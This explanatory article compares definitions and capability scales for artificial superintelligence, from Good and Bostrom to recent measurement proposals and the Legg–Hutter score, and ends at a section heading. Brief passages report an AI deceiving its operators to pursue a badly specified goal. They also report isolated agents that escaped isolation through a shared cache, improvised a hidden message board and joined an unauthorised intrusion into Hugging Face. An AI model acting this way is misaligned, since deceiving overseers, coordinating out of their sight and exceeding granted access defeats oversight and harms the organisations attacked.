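# Artificial superintelligence: how the highest level of AI capability is defined, measured and treated in risk frameworks

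## What does superintelligence mean, and how does it differ from human-level AI?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is general AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and negotiating contracts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about human level across most of those tasks. Narrow AI handles only one task or a small set of tasks, at any level of skill. Definitions vary enough that one writer may use AGI for a system that another would call superintelligence.

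*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, defines an AGI as roughly as intelligent as one median human, and an ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. A large company can design a computer chip or run a clinical trial, but one ordinary person cannot, so a system could be well past AGI in this sense and still far short of ASI.

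An AI system that outperforms every human at one task is still far from outperforming them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Stockfish, a chess engine, plays better than any person alive. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate it above the world's top scientists at that task. Both are narrow superhuman AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with the board in view of its camera. Some philosophers use the term "superintelligence" more broadly, to include narrow systems. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, apply the label "domain-specific" superintelligence to Deep Blue, the computer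 that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and to AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi.

General systems can also be superhuman at some tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are, even though they are not yet general enough to count as AGI. The tasks such a system is weaker at keep it out of a higher category, however well it does the others.

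All these labels describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A chess engine, for example, may win by searching through vastly more positions than any grandmaster could consider. Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by capabilities rather than processes, partly because scientists can observe what a machine accomplishes but have no agreed method for determining whether it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds the practical point that a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not its internal processes count as thought.

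### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence predates the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read literally, this definition is so strict that it would exclude a machine that outdid everyone at mathematics, law and medicine but wrote mediocre poetry. Good then argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. That argument requires superiority only at designing machines, so the definition is much stricter than it needs to be.

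Three decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) relaxed the "all" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. A machine that calculates brilliantly but has poor social skills therefore does not qualify, though one that is only bad at poetry might. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence has experiences and whether it runs on a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

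Good and Bostrom both wrote of surpassing humans by a lot. Chalmers separated surpassing from surpassing by a lot, and gave each its own name:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

On this scheme, a machine slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person who ever lived is AI+, which is far short of superintelligence (AI++). Chalmers needed the middle category because his argument goes from AI to AI+ and then from AI+ to AI++. For simplicity, he openly assumes that a single measure of intelligence can rank people, mice and machines. The comparison with a mouse conveys the size of the gap, but it is hard to think of a test on which a mouse and a physicist would both get informative scores.

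The definition people now quote most often comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Erler and Müller quote it, a superintelligence is an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The earlier phrase "practically every field" has become "virtually all domains of interest", which lets readers ignore domains nobody cares about. The larger change is from "the best human brains" to "humans". This is weaker if read literally, because a chess program can greatly exceed the performance of humans in general and still lose to a grandmaster.

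Bostrom almost certainly did not intend that. A later chapter of the same book, quoted by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), describes superintelligences that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This wording restores the comparison with the best minds but changes "virtually all" to "many". A system that is far better than the best scientists, engineers and strategists but a poor judge of other people's feelings would fit the later wording. Whether it fits the earlier one depends on how much of human life is included in the domain it is bad at. Wilks reports that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. The vagueness did little harm in a book about the distant consequences of such machines, but it matters more to anyone who has to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

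### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could be "super".

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats the example of a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain on a computer. Running at ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep. The thesis would need to be in a subject like philosophy or pure mathematics, because cell cultures would grow no faster than before. Wilks similarly objects that a superfast mind would still have to move its hands at the normal rate. Bostrom's partial answer, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group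 guide to his book, is that such a mind might be very small or live in a virtual world.

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. For example, a million human-level programs could reread every clinical trial ever published, a handful each, and pool their findings. *Superintelligence 5* notes that this form does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and gives finding a fact on the internet as an example of work that mostly doesn't. A person who worked ten times faster would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one.

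Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, had already illustrated the idea with a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human one however much it was sped up. By analogy, some other mind might have something that no amount of human thought could supply. At the time, Bostrom called a merely accelerated human-like brain "weak" superintelligence and a qualitatively better one "strong", and admitted that the line between them might not be clear-cut.

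Researchers disagree about whether speed alone can make a mind superintelligent. Wilks thinks it cannot, because fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent, but Bostrom's speed superintelligence starts from a mind that can already do everything a human mind can. Chalmers raises a more serious objection. He treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a mind that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. Speed matters more for some tasks than others. An accelerated human brain would get the same score as before on an exam with no time limit, but it may beat every human team in the world at designing a new encryption scheme within a few days. Since most definitions of superintelligence are about performance, there is a good case for counting speed.

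Bostrom also claims that a superintelligence of any one form could, over time, develop the technology to create the others, so all the forms could eventually reach the same capabilities even though they differ in what they can do directly. Wilks finds this odd. Processors have become enormously faster, but Wilks argues that AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, and that faster processing itself contributed little. However, a sped-up community of researchers would spend its time producing better theories and algorithms, so this history is compatible with Bostrom's claim. The claim does assume that human-level minds, given enough time, can work out how to build a qualitatively better mind. Nobody has shown that they can, and the dog example gives some reason for doubt.

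### A million copies of a human-level system

Suppose a company builds an AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, a system with the general ability of one median person, and runs a million copies, each at a hundred times human speed. Has it built a superintelligence?

Anyone with enough computers can copy an AI program exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can keep sharing what they learn. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten more years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Someone who can run one AI instance today could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

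The definitions lead to different answers. For Chalmers, the extra speed adds no intelligence, so each copy is still a modest AI. Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, each copy seems to be a speed superintelligence, and the million together may also be a collective superintelligence. Under his 1998 definition, the answer depends on whether the network forms a single intellect, as Bostrom allowed networked computers to do, or is more like a company, which he excluded. Genewein and colleagues accept that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances. They set the threshold at the level of large expert groups, so they don't need to separate individuals from collectives, and the million copies qualify if they pass it by working together.

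It is far from obvious that they would clear it. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, a user called PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. These estimates are informal, and the commenters disagreed about the cause of the decline. One knew of no readily available evidence that would clearly separate the explanations. The cause matters for the copies because programs that share their memories directly might avoid the slowdown if it happens because scientists cannot absorb each other's work. If the remaining problems are just harder, a million median minds may stay stuck on them for a long time.

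The answer also depends on how capable each copy is. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performance at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks. Its "bare baseline" for superintelligence is a large number of such systems running at a hundred times human speed with excellent coordination. Genewein and colleagues would place even a single broadly expert-level system above AGI, and say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

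### Which tasks, which humans, how large a margin

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to choose which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, and by how much it must win.

Definitions that use phrases like "virtually all" refer to a share of human tasks, but nobody has listed those tasks. OpenAI's charter limits its definition of AGI to "economically valuable work", which economists can measure. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. Most definitions omit physical tasks, so a system could meet them without being able to do any. Some authors also require the ability to learn new tasks, arguing that no developer can prepare a system for everything it might encounter.

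People differ enormously in ability, so there is no single "human level" to exceed. Good compares the machine with any individual, however clever, but a machine could far surpass every individual and still perform worse than a well-run research institute. Such a machine would meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence but not Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI. People can also do more as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by comparing ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010.

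Definitions differ in how large a margin over humans they require. The top level of Morris and colleagues' five-level scale sets the lowest bar, which is to outperform everyone by any amount. Genewein and colleagues require the system to beat their army of experts reliably and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse implies a still larger margin. On some tasks, no large margin is possible because humans already do them perfectly. Yudkowsky's example in *Superintelligent* is tic-tac-toe, which ends in a draw when both sides play correctly, so no machine can beat a careful human at it. He therefore counts a system as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either better than all humans by a significant margin or impossible to improve on.

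## How do capability scales define their top level?

A capability scale sorts AI systems into ordered levels by what they can do. These scales differ in what they put at the top. Some place superintelligence just above the best individual, some place it above an entire research field, and some have no level for it.

### The Levels of AGI matrix

The best-known scale is the matrix that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023 and have since revised. It classifies systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks over which the system reaches a given performance. Generality has two values, narrow and general. Performance runs from Level 0, for software without AI such as a calculator, to Level 5.

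| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
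| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, the middle levels would be far too easy to reach, because most people in the world speak little or no English.

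The choice of comparison group matters less at Level 5, since the best writer in English is the best whether the group is all of humanity or only novelists. The size of the step from Level 4 to Level 5 depends on how far the best person is above the 99th percentile, which depends partly on how many people have the skill. If ten million people can program, a system exactly at the 99th percentile still has 100,000 people ahead of it. If only 200 people can read some ancient script, a system at that percentile has two people ahead of it. The step can therefore range from trivial to enormous, depending on the task.

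The meaning of "outperforms" is also somewhat unclear. Deep Blue beat Kasparov and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, yet both are at Level 4. Morris and colleagues don't explain why, and they call the placements approximate. Each machine lost one game in its match, so perhaps Level 5 is for systems that win more reliably.

Another open question is whether the humans an AI is compared with may use tools. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety technology would not be very informative, because real drivers have it. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For some tasks, such as chess, the answer changes whether an AI outperforms all humans. A grandmaster who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish, so Stockfish does not outperform all humans if they may use chess engines.

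A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. An Expert AGI has to be at or above the 90th percentile on most of them, and it can be much better on some. Morris and colleagues do not say how many tasks make "most". They mention 90% of a benchmark as a possible rule but do not adopt it. They expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required.

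The rule sets no minimum performance on the remaining tasks. A system that outperforms everyone at 95% of tasks but cannot do the other 5% at all might qualify as ASI, even if that 5% included noticing its own mistakes and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues also write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. That test would disqualify this system, and they do not explain how the two rules fit together.

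Level 5 systems might also do things that no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. A system that has any success at such a task outperforms every human at it. A tester could therefore inflate the share of tasks on which a system is superhuman by adding many of these tasks, even if the system got no better at anything people do.

The matrix also classes every system as either narrow or general, which is a further problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this binary treatment and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Their objection is strongest at the top level. A system that outperformed every scientist in every science, but could not run a meeting or write a decent novel, would fit poorly in either category.

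### Risk and autonomy at Level 5

Morris and colleagues also connect the levels to risks. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI is likely to displace many workers but should make fewer mistakes than weaker systems. Many concerns about existential risk are most likely to arise at Exceptional AGI and ASI. Their example is a system that outperforms its human operators at a broad range of tasks and deceives them to achieve a badly specified goal. The risk they tie to ASI alone is that the first country to build it might gain a large geopolitical or military advantage.

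On this account, extreme risk begins around the 99th percentile, below the top level. This is plausible for deception, because a system only has to deceive its own operators, who are rarely the most skilled people in the world.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level is used, so a company could build an ASI and use it only as a consultant. Morris and colleagues expect Exceptional AGI or ASI to unlock full autonomy, with risks such as misalignment and concentration of power. They assume that a fully autonomous system can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and consult people when appropriate. A misaligned system running unsupervised would therefore not meet their description, although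 it would be fully autonomous in the ordinary sense.

Developers already let agents below Level 4 act on their own, and this autonomy can evidently become a problem before agents outperform all humans. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared software cache and improvised a message board. Seven hundred of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper uses the incident to illustrate how early general AI can fail at working in groups.

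### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues describe their ASI as similar to Level 5, except that it has to outperform large groups of experts, not just individual ones. They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from all of humanity, could hypothetically achieve, either through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. The bar on every task is therefore at least as high as the best individual's performance. It may be no higher for a crossword puzzle, but it is higher for designing a passenger aircraft, which a large team can do better than any individual.

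In their illustration, tens of thousands of coordinated experts, equivalent to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, spend ten years on one problem. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 person-years of work. An ASI would reliably produce something better in about one year.

The experts can use only the technology of 2010 because better tools, which now include AI, make people more capable. If the experts could use the latest AI, every advance in AI would raise the standard an ASI has to beat. Fixing the date prevents this, though the experts would still have some narrow superhuman AI. Chess engines were already stronger than any grandmaster in 2010, so an ASI would have to beat those engines at chess.

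Fixing the date does not keep the comparison completely constant, because people can invent a lot in ten years. Real AI researchers started with the technology of 2010 and had built AlphaGo and GPT-3 by 2020, though they also got faster chips during the decade. If the hypothetical experts can also build new tools, they may have fairly capable AI by the end of their decade. Genewein and colleagues say only that the experts would not have enough time to build an ASI first and use it to solve the problem.

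They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They note that this sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, since a system could beat every human group and still benefit from working with one, for example if people catch errors that it tends to miss. They add that the definition encourages people to make a common mistake, which is to overlook that humans would still have to use the system to produce things humans find worthwhile, even if they could no longer contribute any cognitive work. They therefore kept the comparison with experts.

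The rejected definition is easier to test. Testers could give a system human helpers and see whether its results improve, but nobody can assemble a research field and equip it as it was in 2010. Genewein and colleagues accept a standard that nobody can test directly because they do not need a precise threshold. They treat intelligence as a continuum measured by the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical average of performance over all computable tasks.

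### A statistical test against teams of experts

Some authors do want a precise threshold. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a scale that runs from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, full AGI, and AAI-5, superintelligence. Testers sort tasks into families and give the same tasks to the system and to teams of experts, under the same constraints, including price caps. For each family they calculate a margin:

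margin = (system's average score − experts' average score) ÷ standard error of the difference

Scores run from 0 to 1. The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2 standard errors, which corresponds to about 95% confidence that the system and the experts really differ.

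Passing this test shows that the system is better than the experts, but the difference may be small. Suppose it beats them by 0.01 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks in the family, the standard error is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so the same system passes. Genewein and colleagues' factor of ten in speed is a much more demanding kind of margin.

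Chojecki also requires the system to cover at least 95% of the families, but the same condition requires a sufficient margin in every family, which would make coverage 100%. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 95% as a reminder, but treats 95% as enough in a later proof. It is therefore unclear whether a system that beats the experts in 49 out of 50 families is a superintelligence.

Five more conditions have little to do with beating experts:

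- Self-improvement must not slow down in at least 80% of families, and may slow only slightly in the rest.
- Scores for coordination and for making accurate, well-calibrated predictions must be at least 0.9, as must the score for physical action if the system has a robot body.
- The system must complete work cheaply enough to score at least 0.9 on economic throughput.
- It must regularly adopt new tools or revise itself, with evidence that these changes cause improvements.
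- Its overall score must be two fixed steps above its score at AAI-4.

In one version of the last condition, each step divides the distance from a perfect score by about 2.7. A system that scored 0.90 when it reached AAI-4 would then need about 0.986.

These conditions exclude some systems that most people would call superintelligent. A system that outperformed every team of experts at everything would not qualify if it had stopped revising itself and adopting new tools, or if it were too expensive to run. Cost and self-improvement matter a great deal for predicting a system's effect on the world, but they are separate from its current capability.

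Chojecki also proves that a system at AAI-3, which the paper calls "baby AGI", reaches AAI-5 in finite time under certain assumptions. One is that whenever the system's margin over experts in a family is too small, the margin grows at some minimum rate as the system uses resources. Anything that grows at a minimum rate eventually passes any fixed threshold, so the proof assumes the hardest part of its conclusion.

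### Outperforming every mix of human abilities

Imas and colleagues define superintelligence within an economic model of firms. They describe each worker, human or AI, by a list of abilities. In their main example, these are coding, writing and coordination (how well the worker works with others). Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average coding and writing scores. A low score in either skill pulls this mean down sharply, so a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both would therefore be more competent than any of these people working alone, but less competent than the team.

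The convex hull of human abilities is the set of all average profiles that human teams can reach. If each person is a point on a graph, the hull is everything enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points. An AI within the hull is "minimal AGI", and one that dominates it is superintelligent.

Dominating the hull is in one respect no harder than beating individuals. A team's average can't be higher than its best member's score, so no team averages more than 9 at coding. An AI therefore meets the definition if it beats the best human at each ability separately: the best coder at coding, the best writer at writing and the best coordinator at coordination.

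It also leaves some AIs classified as neither superintelligent nor minimal AGI, even though they outperform the best human team at the combined job. For example, an AI that scores 6 at both skills has a competence of 6, which is higher than any mix of coders and writers. It does not dominate the hull, because the best coders are still better at coding, and it does not lie within the hull either.

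In their example, Imas and colleagues require more of an ASI than individual ability. It must also be "supercooperative", meaning that output per copy keeps rising as more copies join. Human firms in the example work best with six or seven people, because beyond that size the burden of coordination outweighs the benefit of dividing the work. Supercooperative AI has no best team size. This matters for the earlier question of whether a million copies of a human-level system would amount to a superintelligence. The copies would do best as one organisation if they were supercooperative, and as many small teams if they were not.

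Current agents seem to be well below the top level. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of language-model agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%.

In this model, some human specialists keep working in a small market even when the AI is superintelligent, because their wages are low enough to compete with the cost of running it. Imas and colleagues limit this result to AI around the threshold and do not consider what happens if it improves further. The result still shows that an AI can be better than every human at everything without making all human work uneconomic.

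### A fixed distance above the best human

The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) has separate milestones for matching the best humans and for far exceeding them. Its first milestones concern AI research. An Automated Coder could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could also replace its human researchers. A later milestone is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet this milestone, a system placed in the present day must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

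AI Futures requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to have a lead over the best human at a job that is twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Professions differ in size and in how strictly they select people, so AI Futures standardises the comparison by defining the "median professional" as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university admission test, had trained for the job.

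The required lead varies by task. It is zero at tic-tac-toe, where the best player and the median professional both play perfectly, and very large in mathematical research, where the best person is far ahead of the median. The other definitions either ignore the size of the lead or require the same kind of lead on every task.

AI Futures measures these gaps in standard deviations. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the human population, as if from parallel Earths, finding the AI's percentile among them, and converting that percentile to standard deviations on a normal curve. If the best human is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, an ASI must be about 14.3 standard deviations above the median. On a normal curve, roughly one person in 5 × 10<sup>45</sup> would be that good. No sample of real people could confirm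 that figure. It is also doubtful that ability follows a normal curve so far beyond anyone who has ever lived, and a slightly different curve would give a very different threshold.

### Scales that have no level for superintelligence

OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, has five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. An AI at the top stage can do the work of an organisation. The stages describe increasingly ambitious kinds of work, and only the second, human-level problem solving, compares the AI's performance with people's. The scale has no level for superintelligence because it does not measure how far a system exceeds humans.

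It is therefore hard to say how the last stage relates to the top of other scales. An AI that could do all the work of Boeing or Pfizer better than their employees would be beyond Morris and colleagues' Level 5 on many tasks. But running a mediocre travel agency might also count as doing the work of an organisation, and an AI could do that without being better than the best human at anything. Chojecki's complaint that scales like this one describe stages without giving a test for reaching them applies here.

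*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a test, but it stops at human level. An AI counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. Ten of these abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

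The score cannot represent superintelligence because each ability counts for at most 10%. GPT-5 already got the full 10% for mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. An AI that could prove every open conjecture would get the same 10%. High marks in one area cannot make up for low marks in another. An AI that could not store new long-term memories, an ability on which GPT-5 scored 0%, would get 90% even if it were superhuman at the other nine abilities, which is less than the 100% a well-educated adult would get.

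Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. They wanted to measure abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and excluded a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know. Their test is useful for finding what a system lacks compared with a person, but it cannot measure improvement once a system reaches 100%.

### One system under every definition

Would a hypothetical system count as a superintelligence if it beat the best individual at 90% of cognitive tasks, equaled the median adult at the other 10%, and lost to teams of experts?

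| Definition | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | ASI if 90% counts as "most"; otherwise Level 2 or Level 1 | The required share of tasks is undecided |
| Genewein and colleagues | Between AGI and ASI | It loses to teams of experts |
| Chojecki | Below AAI-5 | It loses to teams of experts |
| Imas and colleagues | Not superintelligent | Some people beat it at the remaining 10% |
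| AI Futures | Not ASI | It is only average at 10% of tasks |
| OpenAI's stages | Unclear | Nothing shows whether it can act or run an organisation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI at most | The score stops at 100% |

Only Morris and colleagues' definition might classify the system as a superintelligence, depending on the share of tasks required, which they did not specify. If testers require superhuman performance at 90% of tasks, the system is an ASI (Level 5), even though it loses to teams. If they require 95%, it falls to Level 2 or Level 1, because some of its weak tasks then count, and on those it only matches the median adult. It is at Level 2 if nearly every adult has learned to do the weak tasks, since the median adult is then also the median skilled adult. It is at Level 1, along with the ChatGPT of 2023, if the weak tasks require training, such as interpreting X-rays, because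 the median adult is much worse at them than the median skilled adult.

Genewein and colleagues would not call this system an ASI in their sense, and would probably put it between AGI and ASI, along with broadly expert-level systems. On Chojecki's scale, it cannot be AAI-5 because it loses to teams of experts. It may not be AAI-4 either, since that level requires matching human professionals in every family of tasks. If the tasks it is weak at form their own families, it fails AAI-4. If they are spread across all the families, strong results on other tasks may hide the weak ones in the average.

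Imas and colleagues' two descriptions of minimal AGI give different results for the invented system, assuming that the tasks it is weak at depend on abilities of their own. In the general model, the system is not minimal AGI because it is better than any human at some abilities and so lies outside the convex hull. In their coding and writing example, minimal AGI is any system that matches or exceeds the average human without beating the best human at every task or being supercooperative. Unless its copies cooperate exceptionally well, the invented system fits this description and gets the same label as a system that only just matches the average human.

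Weakness at a tenth of tasks can matter a lot under AI Futures' test, because jobs combine many tasks. If a job involves ten kinds of task and the weak ones occur at random, the chance that it includes none of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The system would therefore outperform the best humans throughout only about a third of jobs. Average performance at a minor task might be good enough in many of the other jobs, but an ASI has to far exceed the best human in 95% of all jobs. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the system might score 100% if its weak tasks are all too specialised to be included. If the test includes some of them, the system could fall short, because a well-educated adult is likely to be better at them than the median adult.

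Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found a similar pattern lower down the scale. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a performance-based definition, but not under definitions based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might score some definitions differently.

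Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of the papers by Morris and colleagues, Genewein and colleagues, and Imas and colleagues, yet each paper defines the top level differently. The disagreement therefore doesn't come mainly from different camps, and the papers do have different purposes. Morris and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for progress from the chatbots of 2023 onward, Genewein and colleagues wanted to study what might come long after AGI, and Imas and colleagues needed abilities that they could average across a firm.

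The best definition therefore depends on what someone wants to know. Comparing an AI with groups of experts is more relevant to whether it could outcompete a government or a large company, and the hypothetical system does not yet meet that standard. If the concern is that nobody can check the AI's work, the comparison with individuals is more relevant, because reviewers usually work alone and this system is better than any of them at 90% of tasks.

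Definitions also affect forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of that 69-year gap may come from the difference between being able to do a job and replacing the people who do it. Agreeing on definitions would not settle every disagreement, though. The paper also reports that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

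## Can ability beyond human level be placed on a single scale?

Most of the definitions above compare AI with people, which works less well the further a system is above human level. An IQ score, for instance, gives a person's position relative to a group, so it can't measure how far apart two machines are if both outscore everyone in the group. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans.

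They started by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment and responds with an action. In chess, the observation is the position on the board and the reward comes from winning.

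### The Legg–Hutter score

The score adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- Υ(π) is the score of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, including its rules for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments (those a computer could simulate) whose total reward never exceeds 1.
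- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen idealised computer, the "reference machine".
- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments in E.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Environments cannot all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but IQ tests treat 10 as correct.

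Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment with millions of intricate details is complex, but it is trivially easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons, and one of them always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. One agent learns the button games quickly but is bad at chess. The other is a chess engine that plays perfectly but presses buttons at random, so it gets half the available reward in the button games.

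| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess engine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.0625 × 0.1, or about 0.63, and the chess engine scores about 0.44. Changing only the weights can reverse this ranking. If all three environments counted equally, the engine would average 0.67 and the learner 0.57.

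Real environments have much longer descriptions, so chess would get far less weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

In Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most 2<sup>−1000</sup> to the score, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>. The tasks people most want a superintelligence to do, such as developing cancer drugs, probably belong to environments with long descriptions. A huge improvement at these tasks would barely change the score unless the same ability also helped in simpler environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score, and suggest that a human's score might not be very high compared with those of some machine learning algorithms.

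### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

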